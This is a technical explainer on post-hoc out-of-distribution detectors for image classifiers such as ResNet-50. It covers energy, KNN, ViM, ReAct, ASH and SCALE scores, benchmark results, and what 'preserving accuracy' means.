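# Post-hoc out-of-distribution detection for image classifiers and its effect on classification accuracy

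## What a post-hoc detector adds to an image classifier

An image classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list, which comes from its training data. A network trained on ten kinds of object has ten possible outputs and no output for "none of these", so it also gives one of the ten labels to a page of text or a square of random noise. An image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the classes in the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of them. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying OOD images.

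Photographs tend to show several things at once, which slightly complicates deciding what counts as OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, count an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any ID class, even in the background. When a detector flags such an image, the surrounding system can ask a person, move to a safe state or withhold the label. ID images should be classified as before.

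The classifier's own confidence is the obvious signal to use for detecting OOD images, although it is unreliable as a probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that its average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%. But they also found that confidence tends to be lower on OOD images than on correctly classified ones, so it can still be useful for ranking images by how likely they are to be OOD.

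A post-hoc detector takes a network that is already trained, computes one number per image from quantities inside it, and compares that number with a threshold. Part of the appeal is that the network doesn't need retraining. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that repeated rounds of training and deployment get harder as models grow. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 such detectors and sorted them by what they work on: the network's final outputs, activations or weights that the detector first alters, internal features, or features and outputs together.

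### One image through a ResNet-50

Those quantities are easiest to see in an example with one image. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that many detection papers use as their test case. Suppose its input is a photograph of a goldfish, one of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet-1K dataset.

In the widely used copy of the network documented on PyTorch's *resnet50* page, the software resizes the photo to 256 pixels, cuts out the central 224 × 224 square, rescales the pixel values to between 0 and 1, and normalises each of the three colour channels with a fixed mean and standard deviation. The network then receives 150,528 numbers as input.

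Convolutional layers come next. Each one slides small filters across the grid and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Through the layers, the grid shrinks from 112 × 112 to 7 × 7, while the number of channels (separate maps of responses) grows from 64 to 2,048. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, an averaging step then replaces each 7 × 7 map with its mean, which leaves 2,048 numbers. These are the penultimate features, usually written h. None is negative, because the last operation before the averaging sets negative responses to zero.

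One linear layer remains. For each class k it holds 2,048 weights wₖ and one constant bₖ, and it computes

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

The result zₖ is the logit of class k, a raw number with no fixed range. There are 1,000 of them, and PyTorch's code returns them as the network's output. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label is the class with the largest pₖ. Since the exponential function is increasing, that is also the class with the largest logit, so finding the label doesn't require computing the softmax.

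The classifier labels every image because any list of 1,000 logits has a largest entry. The softmax probabilities also sum to 1 across the 1,000 known classes, which leaves no probability for an image that belongs to none of them.

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of all ID test images that the classifier labels correctly, before a detector rejects any. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, this baseline depends on which pretrained weights are used. PyTorch lists 76.13% for its older ResNet-50 weights and 80.858% for a newer set.

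### Scores, thresholds and two ways of grading them

A detector assigns each image x a detection score S(x), which is usually defined to be higher for more familiar images. It accepts the image if S(x) is at least a threshold λ and rejects it otherwise. Practitioners commonly set λ using only in-distribution (ID) images, so that the detector accepts 95% of them. This is convenient because nobody can collect a representative sample of every kind of image the classifier might receive.

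Take ten images, five of each kind, sorted by score:

| Score | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | ID | ID | OOD | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank ID images above OOD images, without requiring a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that it equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The images in the table form 25 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The OOD image with a score of 10 ranks above three ID images, and the one with a score of 6 ranks above one. The other 21 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 84%.

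FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of ID images. With only five ID images, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 5. The detector then also accepts the OOD images that score 10 and 6, so FPR95 is 40%.

FPR95 is more sensitive than AUROC to the least familiar ID images. If the ID image at 5 had scored 7, AUROC would have risen from 84% to 88%, while FPR95 would have fallen from 40% to 20%. When a paper reports a large fall in FPR95 without AUROC, the fall may reflect a change in only the least familiar ID images.

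Papers also differ on which images count as "positive". The benchmark suite *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats OOD images as the positives. This choice doesn't affect AUROC, but FPR95, read literally, becomes the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. In the table that figure would be 60%, because catching the OOD image at 10 also means rejecting the ID images at 9, 8 and 5.

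### The datasets

Three ID datasets recur in this research. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which usually serve as the test set. *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) assembled four OOD sets for use with ImageNet: 10,000 iNaturalist photos of 110 plant classes, 10,000 nature scenes from SUN, 10,000 scenes from Places, and all 5,640 images of Textures. Later benchmarks sort their OOD sets into near-OOD, which is hard to tell from the ID images, and far-OOD, which is easy to tell from them.

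The four-set test is seriously flawed because some of its OOD images contain ImageNet objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of several OOD sets and, excluding unclear cases, found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of Textures and 2.5% of iNaturalist. Some source classes overlap outright, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other overlaps are accidental, as when images of the "striped" texture show zebras, which they often do. The test counts a false positive when a detector correctly accepts the zebra. This inflates the measured FPR95 on these sets, especially for classifiers that recognise more of these objects.

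Rozumnyi and colleagues found that 655 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images show something outside all 1,000 classes. One example is a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labeled "electric ray". When these images were used as an OOD test set, even the best pairing of a supervised classifier with a post-hoc detector accepted 64.4% of them as in-distribution at the 95% threshold.

### Three baseline scores

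The simplest detectors need only the logits. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed an energy score, which combines all the logits into one number:

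- Maximum softmax probability: maxₖ exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)
- Maximum logit: maxₖ zₖ
- Energy score: log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Strictly, energy is the negative of the last expression, so it is lower for familiar images. Detectors flip the sign so that a higher score means a more familiar image. Liu and colleagues also include a temperature parameter that rescales the logits, and the formula above sets it to 1.

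Consider a classifier with four classes and the logits (6, 4, 2, 0). Their exponentials are about 403.4, 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 466.4. The maximum softmax probability is 403.4 / 466.4, or 86.5%. The maximum logit is 6. The energy score is the natural logarithm of 466.4, about 6.145. Two changes to the logits show where the scores part ways:

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
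|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4, 2, 0) | 86.5% | 6 | 6.145 |
| (3, 1, −1, −3) | 86.5% | 3 | 3.145 |
| (6, 5.8, 2, 0) | 54.4% | 6 | 6.610 |

In the second row every logit is 3 lower. The softmax does not change, because it depends only on the differences between logits, while the other two scores fall by 3. Liu and colleagues make the same point by showing that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. In the first row that is 6 − 6.145 = −0.145, which is log 0.865. Both terms tend to be higher for ID images, so subtracting one from the other removes some of the difference between ID and OOD images. In their example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, an ID image and a photo of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

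In the third row, only the second-highest logit increases. Confidence drops to 54.4%, the maximum logit stays the same, and the energy score goes up. This matters on ImageNet, where many classes look alike. A clear photo of a dog can get a low softmax confidence because two breeds split the probability, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a detector should not flag such an image as unfamiliar. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, switching from softmax confidence to the maximum logit raised their AUROC from 80% to 87% against Textures and from 79% to 83% against Places365. On CIFAR-10, with its ten fairly distinct classes, the average gain was only 0.14 points. Against one kind of synthetic noise, the switch lowered AUROC from 89% to 79%.

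Energy has a similarly mixed record in its original tests. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Liu and colleagues cut the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.04% to 33.01% by replacing softmax confidence with energy. Average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it fell on Textures. Both methods perform worse with ImageNet's larger label space. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) reports an average FPR95 of 66.95% for softmax confidence and 58.41% for energy on the four-set test with a ResNet-50, so both accepted more than half of the OOD images.

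*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that ID and OOD images often have similar average logits, but that OOD logits are flatter, with a lower peak and higher values elsewhere. A detector can use this difference to tell them apart. According to *TriScore* (2026), some classes also get consistently larger logits on ID data, even when the image provides no stronger evidence for them. *TriScore* therefore subtracts the average ID logits before computing the energy, and uses the adjusted logits only for the detection score.

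All three baselines also leave the classifier's top class unchanged. Each detector reads the logits after the network produces them and doesn't alter them, so if "goldfish" had the largest logit before detection, it still has the largest afterward.

### What "preserving accuracy" can mean

Papers on post-hoc detection often promise to preserve the classifier's accuracy. The phrase covers three claims that are easy to run together.

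In the strictest sense, a detector preserves classification accuracy if every image keeps its original label, the class that the unmodified network predicts. Any detector that only adds a score meets this condition automatically, so no experiment is needed to show that in-distribution accuracy is unchanged.

Some detectors, however, alter the network's activations before computing the score. If the system then takes its prediction from the altered network, the output is an edited label, which may differ from the original. For these methods, "preserving accuracy" usually means that the edited labels are right about as often as the original ones. Individual labels can still change. If, among a hundred images, editing makes three correct labels wrong and three wrong labels correct, accuracy stays the same but six images have new labels. In practice, accuracy often falls slightly. ReAct, which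 caps large activations, reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.08% to 73.75% at the setting that Sun and colleagues preferred for detection. They also note that the system can avoid this loss by using the original activations to label the images the detector accepts, which guarantees identical accuracy.

A user may also care whether in-distribution (ID) images still get an answer. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images rejects the other 5%. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, that is 2,500 rejections, even if the detector never changes a predicted label.

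The harm from those rejections depends on whether the network had labelled the rejected images correctly. With the older PyTorch weights, ResNet-50 labels 38,065 of the 50,000 images correctly. If all 2,500 rejected images were among these, only 35,565 images, or 71.13%, would be both accepted and correctly labelled. If the detector rejected only mislabelled images, the figure would stay at 76.13%, and the rejections would arguably be useful. A detector based on softmax confidence should fall between these two cases, since confidence tends to be lower on mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it to distinguish correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. Standard ID accuracy is 76.13% in all these cases because it counts labels before any rejection, so the effect of wrongly rejected images has to be measured separately.

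## KNN and ViM: scores that leave the prediction untouched

KNN and ViM leave every image's predicted label unchanged, as the three baseline scores do, but they also use the penultimate features. A ResNet-50's last layer turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. An OOD image can therefore have unusual features but ordinary logits. KNN (k-nearest neighbours) measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. ViM (virtual-logit matching) measures how far the features lie outside the region where training features usually vary, and combines that distance with the logits.

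### Mahalanobis distance, the forerunner

An earlier detector worked from features too. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treated the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. Each class c has its own mean μ_c, and all classes share one covariance matrix V, which describes how features spread around their class mean. The score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

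S(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The matrix V⁻¹ rescales each direction by the spread of the training features. If their standard deviation is 4 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a deviation of 2 adds (2/4)² = 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and (2/0.5)² = 16 in the second.

Lee and colleagues motivate the Gaussian model with the known result that if the classes were Gaussian with a shared covariance, the probability of each class given the features would have exactly the softmax form. But the converse doesn't hold, so a softmax classifier can work well on features that are far from Gaussian.

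For a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house-number photos (the SVHN dataset) as OOD images, the plain score had an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for softmax confidence. Changing the input image slightly to raise its score and taking a weighted sum of scores from several layers together reduced FPR95 to 3.6%. However, Lee and colleagues tuned that version on 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset. When they tuned it on adversarial images instead (ID images altered to fool the classifier), FPR95 was 24.2%.

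Mahalanobis distance has given inconsistent results on ImageNet, and feature length seems to be a large part of the reason. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that in one transformer network, images with short feature vectors scored as familiar whether or not they were ID. Scaling every feature vector to length one before fitting the Gaussians cut the average FPR95 over 44 ImageNet networks from 42.5% to 34.9%.

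### How KNN scores an image

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussian model altogether. They had run a statistical test of normality on the features of each class, and the features failed it. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and store the penultimate features hᵢ of each one.
2. Scale each stored vector to length one: zᵢ = hᵢ / ‖hᵢ‖.
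3. Compute z = h / ‖h‖ for the test image, and its distance ‖z − zᵢ‖ to every stored vector.
4. Sort the distances from smallest to largest. The k-th one is r_k, and the detection score is S(x) = −r_k.

The KNN detector can work with unlabelled stored vectors because, unlike the textbook KNN classifier, it doesn't take a vote among the neighbours' labels.

Suppose a network has only two penultimate-layer features and the training set has five images, A to E. An ID test image P has features (15, 8), which become (0.88, 0.47) when scaled to unit length. An OOD test image Q has features (0, 2), which become (0, 1).

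| Training image | Features | Scaled to length one | Distance to P | Distance to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.485 | 1.414 |
| B | (24, 7) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.206 | 1.200 |
| C | (12, 5) | (0.92, 0.38) | 0.095 | 1.109 |
| D | (8, 6) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.153 | 0.894 |
| E | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.434 | 0.632 |

With k = 2, the score is the negative of the second-smallest distance in each column, which gives −0.153 for P and −0.894 for Q. Any threshold between the two accepts P and rejects Q.

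Without the scaling, the order reverses and Q would look more familiar than P. P's two nearest raw vectors are C, at a distance of 4.24, and D, at 7.28, while Q's are E, at 3.61, and A, at 5.39. P points in much the same direction as the training vectors but is long, and long vectors tend to be far from other vectors. Q is short, so it lies close to the other short vectors whatever its direction.

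Scaling removes this effect because the distance between two vectors of length one depends only on the angle θ between them:

‖z − zᵢ‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

Sun and colleagues observed the same problem in a real network, where ID features were longer than OOD features and therefore far apart from each other. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, scaling lowered the average FPR95 from 99.52% to 38.47%, so the unscaled version accepted nearly every OOD image. Müller and Hein caution that OOD features are not shorter in every network, so other networks may not gain as much. Scaling also discards length even where it would help to tell ID and OOD images apart.

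### Choosing k, and what the search costs

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 and used validation data to pick one for each dataset: 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. If only a fraction of the training images is stored, k shrinks in proportion to that fraction. With 1% of ImageNet, or about 12,800 images, the best k was 10. Averaging the distances to the k nearest vectors worked about as well as using only the distance to the k-th.

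They prefer the k-th distance because it has a cleaner theory behind it. It gives an estimate of how densely ID features fill the space around the test image:

p(z) ≈ k / (c · n · r_k^(m−1))

Here n is the number of stored vectors, m is the number of features and c is a constant. The exponent is m − 1 because vectors of length one lie on the surface of a sphere, which has m − 1 dimensions. The larger the distance r_k to the k-th neighbour, the lower the estimated density. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on r_k matches the best possible decision rule for the estimated densities, provided that OOD features are equally likely to fall anywhere ID features are rare.

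That proviso is strong, since real OOD images cluster too. The density estimate is also unreliable at this scale. The bound on its error includes the term (k/n)^(1/(m−1)), which has to approach zero but is about 0.997 for k = 1,000, n = 1,281,167 and m = 2,048. The support for KNN therefore comes much more from experiments than from the theorem.

The main practical drawback is memory use. Storing 2,048 numbers for each of ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images takes about 10.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that storage and search time grow in proportion to the training set, and proposes a detector for which they depend on a much smaller number of chosen reference points. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) offers simpler fixes. It uses two-byte numbers, which halves the memory,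 and suggests storing a subsample or using approximate search.

Storing only a sample of the training images seems to reduce detection accuracy very little. On an ordinary ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 54.68% with every training image stored and 54.32% with 1% of them. The 1% sample would fit in about 105 megabytes. Using it reduced the time per image, including running the network, from 10.31 to 7.04 milliseconds, the same as for softmax confidence. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025), which used approximate search over ImageNet-sized storage, running the network also took longer than finding the neighbours.

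### KNN on ordinary networks

The original KNN experiments cover two kinds of classifier, whose results are easy to confuse. The first is an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. This is the case that matters for a post-hoc method, because the user already has the network.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, KNN's average FPR95 over five OOD sets was 29.15%, compared with 38.02% for Energy and 37.94% for Mahalanobis distance. All three used the same network, which had an ID accuracy of 94.21%. KNN had a lower average than Mahalanobis distance because it was more consistent. Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five sets, including SVHN (9.24% against 27.97%), but accepted 83.50% of the Places365 images.

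The ImageNet results are less favourable than the averages suggest. The table gives FPR95 on the four-set test for ResNet-50 networks, with KNN storing 1% of the training images.

| Training | Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Energy | 55.7% | 59.3% | 64.9% | 53.7% | 58.4% | 86.2% | 75.08% |
| Ordinary | Mahalanobis | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 55.8% | 87.4% | 55.5% | 75.08% |
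| Ordinary | KNN | 59.1% | 69.5% | 77.1% | 11.6% | 54.3% | 84.6% | 75.08% |
| Contrastive | Mahalanobis | 57.2% | 78.2% | 81.2% | 36.4% | 63.2% | 80.1% | 79.10% |
| Contrastive | KNN | 30.8% | 48.9% | 60.0% | 17.0% | 39.2% | 90.6% | 79.10% |

On the ordinary network, KNN beats energy by four points on average, but the whole gain comes from Textures. On the other three sets, energy does better, averaging 60.0% against 68.6% for KNN (lower is better). Energy also has the higher average AUROC. These figures give little reason to switch from energy to KNN if the unfamiliar images are expected to be plants or scenes.

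### KNN on contrastively trained networks

The second kind of classifier learned its features through supervised contrastive training, which pulls together the features of images from the same class. Sun and colleagues call KNN on such a network "KNN+". It had an average FPR95 of 11.07% on CIFAR-10 and, with all training images stored, 38.47% on ImageNet. The paper's headline result is that this ImageNet figure is 24.77 points lower than that of Mahalanobis distance on the same contrastive network.

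The comparison of the two scores is fair, but contrastive training produces a different classifier. It ran for 500 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, compared with 100 for the ordinary network, and for 700 on ImageNet. ID accuracy rose from 94.21% to 95.07% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.08% to 79.10% on ImageNet. (The paper's text gives the ImageNet gain as 2.45 points, but its results table shows 4.02.) KNN contributed to neither gain. A user who can't retrain the network gets neither the extra accuracy nor the lower FPR95.

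The original paper reports no energy results for the contrastively trained networks, so it can't show how much of KNN+'s lead over energy comes from better features. Müller and Hein compared the two scores on a contrastively trained ResNet-50, using five OOD sets that included iNaturalist and Textures but not SUN or Places. The average FPR95 was 47.0% for KNN and 47.3% for energy, so much of KNN+'s lead may come from the contrastive training.

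### How ViM builds an extra logit

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) observed in *ViM* that logit-based and feature-based scores miss different OOD images. Their method therefore turns the unusual part of an image's features into an extra logit, for an imaginary class of unfamiliar images, and compares it with the logits of the real classes.

The first step moves the origin of the feature space so that the constants bₖ drop out. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the class weights wₖ, and let b be the list of constants. Then

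o = −(Wᵀ)⁺ b
h′ = h − o
zₖ = wₖ · h′

where (Wᵀ)⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Wᵀ. The new origin o is a point at which every logit is zero. A network with more classes than features may have no such point, and the formula then gives the closest fit.

The second step finds the directions in which training features vary most. Let X be a matrix with one row h′ᵢ per training image. The eigenvectors of XᵀX that have the D largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace. The remaining eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix R, and the part of h′ that lies outside the principal subspace has the length

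‖Rᵀh′‖ = √(h′ᵀ R Rᵀ h′)

This length is the residual. It tends to be small for ID images, because training features mostly stay within the principal subspace.

The third step puts the residual on the same scale as the logits. Softmax is very sensitive to scale, so a residual of 5 would count for almost nothing beside a logit of 20. ViM multiplies it by a constant α, computed once per network from a sample of training images:

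α = Σᵢ maxₖ zₖ(xᵢ) / Σᵢ ‖Rᵀh′ᵢ‖
z₀ = α ‖Rᵀh′‖

On average over those images, the virtual logit z₀ is then exactly as large as the largest real logit.

Finally, ViM adds z₀ to the list of logits and takes its softmax probability as the score:

ViM(x) = exp(z₀) / (exp(z₀) + Σₖ exp(zₖ))

A high value means an unfamiliar image, so this detector rejects images above its threshold. Wang and colleagues show that a simpler expression, z₀ − log Σₖ exp(zₖ), gives the same ranking. This is the virtual logit minus the energy score, so ViM is effectively the energy score with a penalty for features outside the principal subspace.

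Suppose a network has three features and two classes, with w₁ = (1, 0, 0), w₂ = (0, 1, 0) and constants 1 and −1. The new origin is then o = (−1, 1, 0). If training features vary mostly along the first two axes, the residual with D = 2 is the absolute value of the third coordinate. If the largest logit averages 6 on training images and the residual averages 1.5, then α = 6/1.5 = 4.

| | ID image | OOD image |
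|---|---|---|
| Features h | (5, 3, 1) | (5, 3, 2) |
| Shifted features h′ | (6, 2, 1) | (6, 2, 2) |
| Logits z₁, z₂ | 6, 2 | 6, 2 |
| Energy score | 6.018 | 6.018 |
| Residual | 1 | 2 |
| Virtual logit z₀ | 4 | 8 |
| ViM score | 11.7% | 87.9% |

The two images have identical logits, so a score based only on logits can't separate them. ViM can, because the third feature affects the residual but not either class's logit.

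ViM needs far less storage than KNN. For a ResNet-50 with D = 1,000, the matrix R has 2,048 × 1,048 entries, or about 8.6 megabytes at four bytes each. In the implementation that Wang and colleagues timed, ViM was also much faster than the Mahalanobis score. After the features were computed, scoring 17,632 images on a CPU took 1.49 seconds with ViM and 2,135 seconds with Mahalanobis distance.

### The original ViM experiments

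Wang and colleagues tested ViM on ImageNet with two main networks: BiT, a 101-layer variant of ResNet, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They avoided Places and SUN because they considered many of the images indistinguishable from ID images. Instead, they built OpenImage-O, which has 17,632 photos. At least two people checked each candidate photo against the ten ImageNet classes that a classifier ranked most likely. The other three OOD sets were iNaturalist, Textures without the four categories that overlap with ImageNet, and ImageNet-O, which contains 2,000 images selected to make detectors fail.

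| Score | BiT: average AUROC | BiT: average FPR95 | ViT: average AUROC | ViT: average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 77.25% | 77.83% | 89.40% | 41.65% |
| Energy | 78.48% | 79.68% | 94.90% | 22.43% |
| Residual alone | 84.14% | 56.23% | 92.93% | 30.23% |
| Mahalanobis | 86.62% | 53.34% | 96.02% | 19.45% |
| ViM | 90.91% | 41.46% | 96.23% | 18.07% |

On BiT, ViM beats the residual alone and the logits alone by a wide margin, which is good evidence that the two carry different information. On ViT, it beats Mahalanobis distance by only 0.21 points of AUROC. Wang and colleagues suggest that ViT left less room for improvement because it had trained on the much larger ImageNet-21K before ImageNet.

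Relative to the other scores, ViM did worst on iNaturalist. With BiT, its AUROC there was 89.30%, lower than that of ReAct and of a method that compares softmax outputs with class averages. iNaturalist also had the smallest average residual of the four OOD sets, 4.65, compared with 8.16 for Textures. Photos of unfamiliar plants apparently produce features much like those of familiar plants, so the residual adds little.

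The choice of D made little difference over a wide range. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and 512 for the others. They also tried multiplying α by various factors and found that the unscaled α worked best overall.

The features matter much more. On the contrastively trained ResNet-50 where energy and KNN both had an FPR95 of about 47%, Müller and Hein measured 72.0% for ViM. Since ViM is energy plus a residual penalty, the penalty must have hurt detection on that network. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found more broadly that which scores do well depends on how tightly the features of each class cluster and how closely they line up with the class weights. A good result for KNN or ViM on one network is therefore weak evidence about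 another, even if both have the same architecture.

### Why the label cannot change

The network's label for an image is the class k with the largest wₖ · h + bₖ. KNN compares a rescaled copy of h with stored vectors. ViM uses the logits and a shifted, projected copy of h. Neither method changes h, the weights or the constants, so the label stays the same for every image, network and threshold. The KNN paper lists the same 75.08% accuracy for softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance and KNN because all four entries describe one unmodified network. They are therefore not separate experimental confirmations that accuracy is unchanged.

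The guarantee holds only if the label comes from the original logits. For ImageNet, ViM's extended list has 1,001 entries, and a careless programmer might take the largest as the prediction. Because α makes the virtual logit as large as the top real logit on average, the virtual logit would probably be the largest for many ordinary ID images. Someone using Mahalanobis distance might similarly take the label from the nearest class mean. Lee and colleagues found that these labels were about as accurate as the softmax labels on their datasets, but the two can still differ for individual images.

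A system can also keep the original labels when the detector alters the network, as ReAct does. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (Sun, 2023) makes the same point about DICE, which removes some of the last layer's weights before computing a score.

KNN and ViM don't change the predicted label, but when they reject an ID image, the user gets no answer even if the label was right. They may also be worse than softmax confidence at choosing which ID images to reject. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple scores based on softmax probabilities were the best at detecting misclassified images, on both convolutional networks and transformers. At the same 95% threshold, a feature-based detector could reject more correctly classified images than softmax confidence would.

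The rejections can also fall unevenly across classes. Müller and Hein found that the ID images Mahalanobis distance rejected at the 95% threshold, on a transformer trained on ImageNet, came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes, or 728 after scaling the features to length one. Rejecting 2,500 of the 50,000 validation images at random would have affected about 923 classes. Some classes therefore lose well over 5% of their images, even though every predicted label stays the same.

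## ReAct, ASH and SCALE: editing activations before scoring

ReAct, ASH and SCALE change the penultimate features h before scoring, whereas KNN and ViM use extra information from h without changing it. The last layer turns the edited features h̄ into new logits wₖ · h̄ + bₖ, and a different class may now have the largest logit. The detector computes a score from these new logits, usually the energy score.

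With a ResNet-50, all three methods detect out-of-distribution images much better than the energy score alone. Each takes only a few lines of code, but it is less clear why they work.

### The rules, applied to one feature vector

ReAct (rectified activations) caps every activation at a value c. Sun and colleagues, who proposed it, set c to a percentile of the activations they measured on ID images, so c is the same for every test image. For their ResNet-50, the 90th percentile gave c = 1.00.

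ASH (activation shaping) computes a separate threshold for each image. It finds the p-th percentile t of that image's own activations and sets everything up to t to zero. Its three variants differ in what they do with the activations that survive. Let Q be the sum of all the image's activations, Q_p the sum of those above t, and n the number above t. Then

r = Q / Q_p

In a ResNet-50 no activation is negative, so r is at least 1. It is close to 1 when a few units hold nearly all the activation, and larger when the activation is spread evenly. (With negative activations, positive and negative terms can cancel and r loses this meaning.)

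SCALE comes from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling for Training-Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*. It uses the same r but prunes nothing. The full set of rules is:

- ReAct: h̄ⱼ = min(hⱼ, c)
- ASH-P (prune): h̄ⱼ = hⱼ if hⱼ > t, otherwise 0
- ASH-B (binarize): h̄ⱼ = Q / n if hⱼ > t, otherwise 0
- ASH-S (scale): h̄ⱼ = exp(r) · hⱼ if hⱼ > t, otherwise 0
- SCALE: h̄ⱼ = exp(r) · hⱼ for every j

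Suppose a network has six features, an image gives h = (0.2, 3.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.3, 1.0), c is 1.0, and p is set to keep the two largest activations. The total Q is 6.0 and the two kept activations sum to 4.0, so r = 1.5 and exp(r) ≈ 4.48.

| Rule | Edited features | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | (0.2, 3.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.3, 1.0) | 6.0 |
| ReAct | (0.2, 1.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.3, 1.0) | 4.0 |
| ASH-P | (0, 3.0, 0, 0, 0, 1.0) | 4.0 |
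| ASH-B | (0, 3.0, 0, 0, 0, 3.0) | 6.0 |
| ASH-S | (0, 13.4, 0, 0, 0, 4.5) | 17.9 |
| SCALE | (0.9, 13.4, 2.7, 4.0, 1.3, 4.5) | 26.9 |

ReAct and ASH-P each remove 2.0 from the total, but ReAct takes it all from the largest activation and ASH-P takes it from the four smallest. It is odd that both help with the same task.

DICE (Sun and Li, 2021) edits the last layer's weights instead of the activations. It ranks the weights by how much they contribute to the output and computes the score from only the highest-ranked ones.

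### Detection on the four-set test

The table gives the FPR95 and average AUROC for each method on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. All the methods use the energy score.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no edit | 55.72% | 59.26% | 64.92% | 53.72% | 58.41% | 86.17% |
| ReAct | 20.38% | 24.20% | 33.85% | 47.30% | 31.43% | 92.95% |
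| DICE | 25.63% | 35.15% | 46.49% | 31.72% | 34.75% | 90.77% |
| ASH-P | 44.57% | 52.88% | 61.79% | 42.06% | 50.32% | 89.04% |
| ASH-B | 14.21% | 22.08% | 33.45% | 21.17% | 22.73% | 95.06% |
| ASH-S | 11.49% | 27.98% | 39.78% | 11.93% | 22.80% | 95.12% |
| SCALE | 9.50% | 23.27% | 34.51% | 12.93% | 20.05% | 95.71% |

SCALE accepts about a third as many OOD images as plain energy does. Its AUROC is also more than nine points higher, so the improvement isn't confined to the least familiar ID images. By comparison, KNN only reduced the average FPR95 to about 54% on an ordinary ResNet-50. The Places column deserves little weight because so many of its images contain ImageNet objects.

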